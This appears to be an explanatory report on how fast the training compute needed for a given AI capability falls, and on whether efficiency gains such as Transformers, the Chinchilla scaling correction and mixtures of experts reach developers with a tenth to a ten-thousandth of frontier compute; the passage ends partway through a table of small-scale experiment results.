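# Whether Algorithmic Efficiency Gains Reach AI Developers That Lack Frontier Compute

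## What an efficiency gain is and which developers lack frontier compute

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The number needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling for years, because researchers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data. Estimates of the rate vary widely, but almost all the evidence that the research organisation Epoch AI has gathered suggests that the number falls several-fold each year. Only a few companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, can pay for the largest training runs. Other developers work with a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of that computing power, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement reaches them. The answer matters for competition between AI companies, for export controls on chips, and for how many organisations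 could build a model with a particular ability, including a dangerous one.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. For language models a short formula gives a usable estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the parameter.

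Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, so N counts only the parameters active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP. This leaves out some of the work, such as routing tokens between experts, and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats the formula's results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fifty times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

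Scaling laws are formulas that describe the fairly regular way models improve with more compute. As compute grows, a model's error in predicting new text falls along a power law towards a minimum that more compute can't reduce. Each further step of improvement therefore requires a multiple of the previous compute, which is why people in this field talk in factors of ten.

### Efficiency gains and how to measure them

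An efficiency gain is a change in method or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. The usual measure of its size is the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the function f(C) for which training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches the performance of the old method on C operations. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5×10²³, the compute-equivalent gain is 4.

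The definition uses a function because the factor may change with C. A gain is scale-invariant if its factor is the same at every size, for example 4, and scale-dependent if its factor changes, for example from 2 in a small run to 20 in a large one. Much of the disagreement about small developers is over how common scale-dependent gains are.

DeepSeek's next model is an example of a real gain. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model (the model before fine-tuning) roughly equals V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, although it activates at most 16 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek also trained it on more data, 45 trillion tokens, so the saving in training compute is smaller than the difference in size suggests. The 6ND formula gives about 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a little under half of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek changed the architecture and improved the data at the same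 time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of a cheaper method. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that developers, large and small, can get higher performance from the same budget.

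In the paper's example of falling cost, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Both cheaper chips and better methods contributed to the drop. The paper then describes three hypothetical developers, one with a large budget, one with a moderate budget and an individual with a very small one, none of whom can yet reach some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches X first, the moderate one later and the individual last, by which time the large developer is well past X.

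If a new method lets every developer do four times as much with the same compute, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 4×10²⁴, and one with 10²⁵ can do what used to take 4×10²⁵. The gap in effective compute between them is still tenfold.

This simple model assumes that every developer gets every improvement, that budgets stay constant, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. On the first, they point out that the largest developers can attract the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish their findings.

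### Final training runs and experiments

The 6ND formula covers only the training of one model. Before that run, a company also uses a lot of compute to test ideas, which is called experiment compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as explaining that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run.

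Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024. It was 22.6% at MiniMax, a Chinese company that spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai (also called Zhipu), another Chinese company, which spent $216 million. The rest includes generating training data and training models that were never released, as well as experiments. These percentages are shares of money rather than of computing operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

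Still, the split matters for a smaller developer. At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, a training run of V4-Pro's size costs very roughly $10 million to $50 million. A developer that already knows which recipe works could in principle pay for little beyond that run, while one that has to find the recipe pays several times more.

### Three sizes of compute-poor developer

Frontier compute means the computing budget of the few developers that spend the most at a given date, so the amount that qualifies changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple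 its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

A compute-poor developer has about a tenth of frontier compute or less. That range is very wide, so the table distinguishes three sizes of developer and scales OpenAI's figures down to each.

| Size of developer | H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | Yearly compute budget (2026) | Who is roughly this size |
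|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1.7 million | $50 billion | OpenAI |
| About a tenth | 170,000 | $5 billion | Several Chinese companies, many of them smaller than this |
| A hundredth to a thousandth | 17,000 to 1,700 | $500 million to $50 million | Non-profit and academic groups |
| A single server | 8 | $0.1 million to $0.2 million | Individuals, small research teams |

Real developers, including the Chinese companies, fit these sizes only loosely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses "compute-poor" for companies with around ten times less compute than the leaders, and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI took the underlying figures from press reports on Anthropic and from the two Chinese companies' stock-market filings, and they cover different periods. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on compute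 for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference (running models for users) over the whole year. MiniMax spent $180 million on both together in nine months, and Zhipu spent $192 million in six.

Annualized, MiniMax's spending comes to about $240 million and Zhipu's to about $384 million, which are about a twenty-eighth and an eighteenth of Anthropic's. Together, the two companies spent an eleventh as much as Anthropic. On research and development alone, Anthropic spent about seven times as much as the two combined. "About a tenth" is therefore best read as anything from a tenth down to a few hundredths. The gap is similar for single training runs. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of Grok 4's total, though he had to assume the amount of training data.

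Non-profit and academic groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models, work with a hundredth to a thousandth of frontier compute. A thousandth of Grok 4's compute is 5×10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of 14 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, that training run costs between $600,000 and $3 million. These groups have also fallen behind industry in hardware. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, industry's share of total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

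A single server usually holds eight H100-class chips. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, renting the server for a year costs about $105,000 to $210,000. Running continuously for that year, it performs roughly 4×10²² to 9×10²² useful operations, about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That is enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

### Two positions on who benefits

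Some researchers think developers find and benefit from efficiency gains mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than smaller ones. Epoch AI argues that discovery also favours large developers, because testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty, produced the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying does not obviously favour small developers either, because large companies read their papers too. On this view, a developer with a tenth of frontier compute probably cannot make up the difference through cleverness.

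The opposing view rests on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year, far faster than older estimates. Discovering new methods may not need much hardware either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s, a single server. His count includes only experiments reported in the original papers, and leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. Once a method is published or leaked, a follower can skip the search and use compute only for the final run.

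The two sides are partly answering different questions. A tenfold gap can persist for years even as universities become able to afford capabilities that were at the frontier two years earlier. The two sides do disagree about whether a small developer gets the full efficiency gain. If most of the measured progress comes from gains that depend on scale, the access effect weakens as compute shrinks, and a developer with a single server may benefit little.

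*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large scales, but suggests this may be because researchers developed methods for large runs in response to growing compute. If so, there may be gains at small scale that few people have looked for.

### What has to happen for a gain to reach a small developer

An efficiency gain reaches a particular developer only if all of these hold:

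1. Someone finds it. This may take a frontier company's experiment budget or, for some methods, one server.
2. The developer learns of it. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, and published almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz and colleagues note.
3. It works at the developer's scale. A method that saves a factor of 20 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may save almost nothing at 10²².
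4. It runs on the developer's chips. DeepSeek trains in FP8, an 8-bit number format that cuts computation and memory use, but Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support that format natively, according to Cunningham.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial workaround. It can let a developer benefit from methods it doesn't know about, because the stronger model's developer has already paid to apply them.

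## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Researchers estimate this rate in two ways, both using data on existing models. One is to pick a test score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and draw a line through those models on a graph of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute. The other is to fit a formula relating compute, date and performance to a large set of models, and treat any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain as an efficiency gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain.

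A simple way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a score and track how much compute is needed to reach it. Using this method, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that such estimates can vary about tenfold with the choice of test and score. The measured gain is small for an easy score, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, but for a hard score they might have needed almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the improvement counts as efficiency.

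### The estimate of threefold a year

The figure that people quote most often is about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their starting point was a standard scaling law:

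L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N and D are parameters and tokens as in the 6ND formula, E is the irreducible minimum error (which most of their versions leave out), and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, so the effective values of N and D each grow by a fixed percentage every year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth in efficiency. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year.

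The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it can't separate better methods from better data. Ho and colleagues warned against extending it too far, which matters a good deal for a developer with a single server. Taken at face value, the estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that an extremely small model could match a much larger one by using every modern method.

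Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticised the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. Some have better methods, and developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, part of the benefit of those methods will be attributed to data, and the estimate of progress will be too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the estimate will be too high.

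The error could be large. In the formula, the growth rate of data efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Whitfill concludes, on a first pass, that the fit overstates progress by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the growth rate, so 2.7-fold a year would shrink to about 12% a year if the factor held for parameters as well as data. Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more data or less.

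A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), deals with part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. It combines results on 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, it compares models within three families of Meta's Llama, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ in size. Among leading models, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year beyond what compute explained. Matching one year of that rise with compute alone would take about six times as much compute. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used, ranging from 4-fold a year with Llama 2 to 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and each family has only four models.

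### Catch-up progress since 2023

The much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year comes from Aaron Scher's analysis for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. He distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has that capability. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models at a given level of compute. Nobody can observe frontier progress directly, because that would require knowing how well a huge model trained with old methods would have done. Catch-up may be faster, since followers can train on a leading model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable.

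Scher used the line method. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only the estimates that Epoch rates as confident or likely. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's average of ten tests. His data run from March 2023 to September 2025. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The table gives some of the results.

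| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |

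The median across all the scores is 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes using his own weights, giving more to the scores he trusted, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Leaving out the slope for a score of 45 lowers this weighted average to about 25-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on tests when it reasoned before answering. At a rate of 60-fold a year, a tenfold drop in compute would take about seven months, which is close to the actual gap. Without the reasoning and other later training, however, the two models were about equal.

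Weighing this analysis with earlier work, Scher expected about a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. This forecast is more cautious than the 60 in his title. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training on an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher made the testable prediction that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9×10²³ FLOP.

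### The dispute over inefficient models

One reader objected that the high estimates came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later developer could match them with much less compute without having discovered much, and catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini would be slower. The reader wanted separate estimates for the two groups of models.

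Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was big for removing just two models.

Grok 3 shows how the method can go wrong. It was the first model in the data to score 45, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and, by Epoch's estimate, had used far less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, so Anthropic had probably been more efficient all along. But even without Grok 3, the line for 45 implies that the compute needed falls more than 3,000-fold a year, which is hard to take literally.

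The reader also objected that companies increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but takes more compute with every use. Scher replied that reasoning is an improvement in method, as the transformer was, and that the compute needed for each use is usually too small to matter when the question is whether a model can do something dangerous. The reader thought it did matter for economically useful work.

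The two were close in the end. The reader predicted that the least compute needed for a model to score 65 by September 2026 would be about 3×10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall, but expected the true rate of catch-up progress to be slower than that. So they disagreed mostly about what the test scores measure. Much of the case for a rate well above threefold still holds despite the objection, but the 60-fold figure looks weakly supported.

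### Epoch AI's survey and estimates from late 2026

Anson Ho, who led the work behind the threefold estimate, surveyed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho called Whitfill's criticism of his paper potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

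Ho gave several other reasons for doubt. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and there is almost no public data on how much they use after pre-training. Trends fitted to only a handful of models can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. A rate of 10-fold a year implies that training became a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, although the two models' designs are not that different. Ho suspects that much of the gap comes from better data and a few methods that save more compute as training runs grow.

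Still, he thinks "several times per year" is right, because different methods give broadly similar results and individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, despite using about the same amount of training compute. Such comparisons suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

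Work from the second half of 2026 mostly reuses these estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year and notes that a legal limit on training compute has to fall as methods improve. After two years, a limit would need to be 9 times lower at the slow end of that range and 3,600 times lower at the fast end. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but the main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model. The other three are based on training and serve as a cross-check.

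| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, measured | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 30,000× by score |
| MIRI, Scher's forecast | Catch-up, the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
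| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The spread in these rates makes a big difference to small developers. Suppose a developer has a thousandth of the compute that a capability requires today, its compute stays constant, and it benefits fully from every efficiency gain. It would have to wait a little over six years for that capability if the compute required fell 3-fold a year, three years at 10-fold, and 20 months at 60-fold.

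### Five kinds of progress

A single rate also combines very different kinds of improvement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) sorts them into five groups. He says he wrote the piece quickly and is not an expert on training language models, and he revised it after criticism.

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the network's architecture. Byrnes thinks the transformer was a very large gain, and guesses that everything since 2018 adds up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.
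- Techniques that let a model handle long inputs. He considers these very important but couldn't put a number on them.
- Optimizations for particular hardware, such as faster code and lower-precision number formats. These have a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including text by paid experts, filtered web pages and text that stronger models write.
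- New abilities that he doesn't think of as efficiency, such as long reasoning, tool use and understanding images.

On this account, the threefold estimate mostly reflects the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data, whose advantages grew as training runs became larger. Byrnes takes that argument from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Readers replied that those experiments stop at methods from 2023 and omit many that DeepSeek and Moonshot have used since. Byrnes then raised his estimate for the first group from 3- to 5-fold to 10-fold. Another reader argued that reasoning should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a larger one that doesn't reason. That seems right if an efficiency gain is anything that lowers the training compute needed for a capability.

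Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on one server with eight H100 chips, which costs $73. That is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
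|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimizations | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

These factors are his guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total, but they show how much a fall in cost can differ from a fall in compute. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation, and most optimizations get more operations out of the same chip, but only improvements in algorithms and data reduce the number of operations that training takes. Together, those improvements account for a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

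That is far below the recent catch-up estimates, but it is a single case at a very low level of capability. It is also one of the clearest examples of the access effect at the smallest scale, because anyone who can rent one server for an afternoon can now train a model that took a leading company a week to train in 2019.

### The cost of training and the price of use

The price of using a model has also fallen fast, and people sometimes confuse this with the fall in compute needed to train one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of test fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After limiting the analysis to open-weight models and adjusting for hardware prices to remove those effects, the study attributes a fall of about 3-fold a year to better methods. This matches the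 threefold estimate for training only by coincidence, because it concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to create one.

Training compute and the cost of using a model can move in opposite directions. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B, but it costs more to use because its price per token is about the same and it writes many more tokens when reasoning. A company can also spend extra compute training a small model for longer, so that it has a capable model that is cheap to run. Byrnes thinks most of the fall in the cost of use comes from large developers distilling their best models into small ones. A small developer can rent or download such a model cheaply and still be unable to train one like it.

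### Who obtained the gains

None of these rates shows how the gains divide between large and small developers. The statistical models assume that all developers have equally good methods at a given date, so they cannot capture differences between them. Whitfill notes, for example, that the formula would not allow Anthropic to have better methods than xAI, or xAI to have better methods than universities.

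The line method follows whichever developer used the least compute. In Scher's data, the line for a score of 25 starts with Llama 3.1 405B, and a key later point is EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a tiny model from the South Korean conglomerate LG. This shows that LG could reach that score with little training compute in 2025. It doesn't show that a university could have done so, or how much compute LG first used on experiments and larger models. The line also leaves out efficient models whose compute outsiders can't estimate, such as OpenAI's o1, so some of the apparent catching up may come from methods that a frontier company already had.

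## Whether efficiency gains are smaller for small training runs

A single rate, such as "threefold a year", implies that efficiency gains save the same share of compute in every training run. If they save a smaller share in small runs, a developer with little compute will progress more slowly than the quoted rate, even if it knows the methods. Experiments on language models suggest that the two largest gains of the past decade depended on scale, but these experiments are weaker evidence of how much smaller the gains are for small developers today.

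### How a steeper scaling curve makes a gain grow

Scaling laws describe the reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove. Suppose it equals A·C^(−a) with an old method and B·C^(−b) with a new one. C is training compute, A and B are constants, and the exponents a and b set how steeply the loss falls. The compute-equivalent gain f follows from setting the two losses equal, with the new method using C/f operations:

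A·C^(−a) = B·(C/f)^(−b)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. With a/b = 0.75, for example, f grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP then cuts it by a factor of 50 at 10²² FLOP. It saves nothing at about 1.6×10¹⁵ FLOP, and below that it is worse than the old method.

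C in this formula is the compute that the old method would need. The gain grows a little faster with the compute a developer uses for the new method, with an exponent of b/a − 1, or one third in this example. A developer that uses 1,000 times as much compute as another therefore gets 10 times the gain.

### The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' threefold rate implies. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the November 2026 revision of their paper. They began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time, on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each improvement, they compared how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss with and without it.

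| Improvement | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer instead of after | How the network rescales its internal values | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for updating parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How update size changes during training | Under 1.05× |

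The improvements raised efficiency less in combination than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was the dominant kind in language modelling before the Transformer. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. They think this is because the parts of a modern model work well together, so putting a single old part into it reduces efficiency more than that part did in an older model.

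Mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from earlier studies of 2-fold, 3-fold and 1.6-fold, respectively. These bring the small-scale total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on web text. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The ratio a/b is therefore 0.72 to 0.75 for a switch from the LSTM to either Transformer, close to the example above. Switching to the Transformer made the curve steeper, while the refinements added after 2017 shifted the curve a little and barely changed its slope.

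The other scale-dependent gain comes from correcting the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, partly with a model named Chinchilla, that developers should increase training data about as fast as parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction from the Chinchilla scaling law, without training new models.

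The mistake mattered little at first because the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give similar results for small training runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 270 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla rule gives 230 million and 7 billion. At 10²³ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The efficiency gain from the correction is a factor of close to 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3×10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵.

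For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a training budget of 1.3×10²² FLOP. At that size, switching from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by the Kaplan rule multiplies efficiency by 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and all the scale-invariant innovations together by 2.6. The combined gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply.

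At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain over the same period is only about 20-fold, or roughly 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is slower than hardware progress, since Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement in ten years.

### How firm these figures are

The total has changed a lot between versions. The first version gave 21,400-fold, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave 6,930-fold. Part of the difference arises because the earliest figures extrapolate to the compute of 2025, about 2×10²³ FLOP, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the first version. That does not explain the difference between the 6,930-fold and 3,360-fold estimates, which cover the same years. The share from scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90%.

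The power laws fit the measured runs closely, but the largest of those runs used only around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI, makes a similar criticism of the first version and adds that the amount of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

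The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of network and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one, but they accept that a thorough search for better settings could change the result. For example, they note that researchers long thought SGD much worse than Adam (the optimiser from which AdamW derives) for training Transformers, until later work nearly closed the gap with better settings.

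The basic finding is still plausible. The Transformer's advantage grew within the measured range, and the Chinchilla correction is based on much larger runs by other researchers. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size at 10²² FLOP.

### Progress depends on the method used for comparison

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, so no new algorithm is introduced along the series. Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because each model is larger than the last and the Transformer's advantage rises with size. Compared with dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the gain is 2-fold for every model, so the growth rate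 is zero.

The same effect complicates comparisons between developers. Suppose two developers both train Transformers, and one has 1,000 times as much compute as the other. To match their results with LSTMs, the larger developer would need about 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller one, because its gain from using Transformers is about ten times bigger. This makes the benefits of Transformers look very unequal, but the 10,000-fold figure has little practical meaning because nobody would now train a large LSTM.

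The change in slope does widen the quality gap between their models. The smaller developer's reducible loss would be about 1.6 times the larger one's with the measured LSTM exponent, and about 1.9 times with the modern Transformer's. Both developers do better than they would have with LSTMs, but the larger one improves more. This is a version of the performance effect that occurs even when both have the same method.

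### Methods that help at every size

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort individual methods into two groups. They call a method compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives little or no benefit, or does harm, until compute is high.

From published results, they estimated gains of 20-fold to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7-fold to 11-fold for mixtures of experts, and about 5-fold to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. They classed all three as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they classed as compute-independent. Josephson (2025), one of the paper's authors, puts the compute-dependent share of the cumulative gain at perhaps 99% in *How fast can algorithms advance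 capabilities?*

Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
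| These three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

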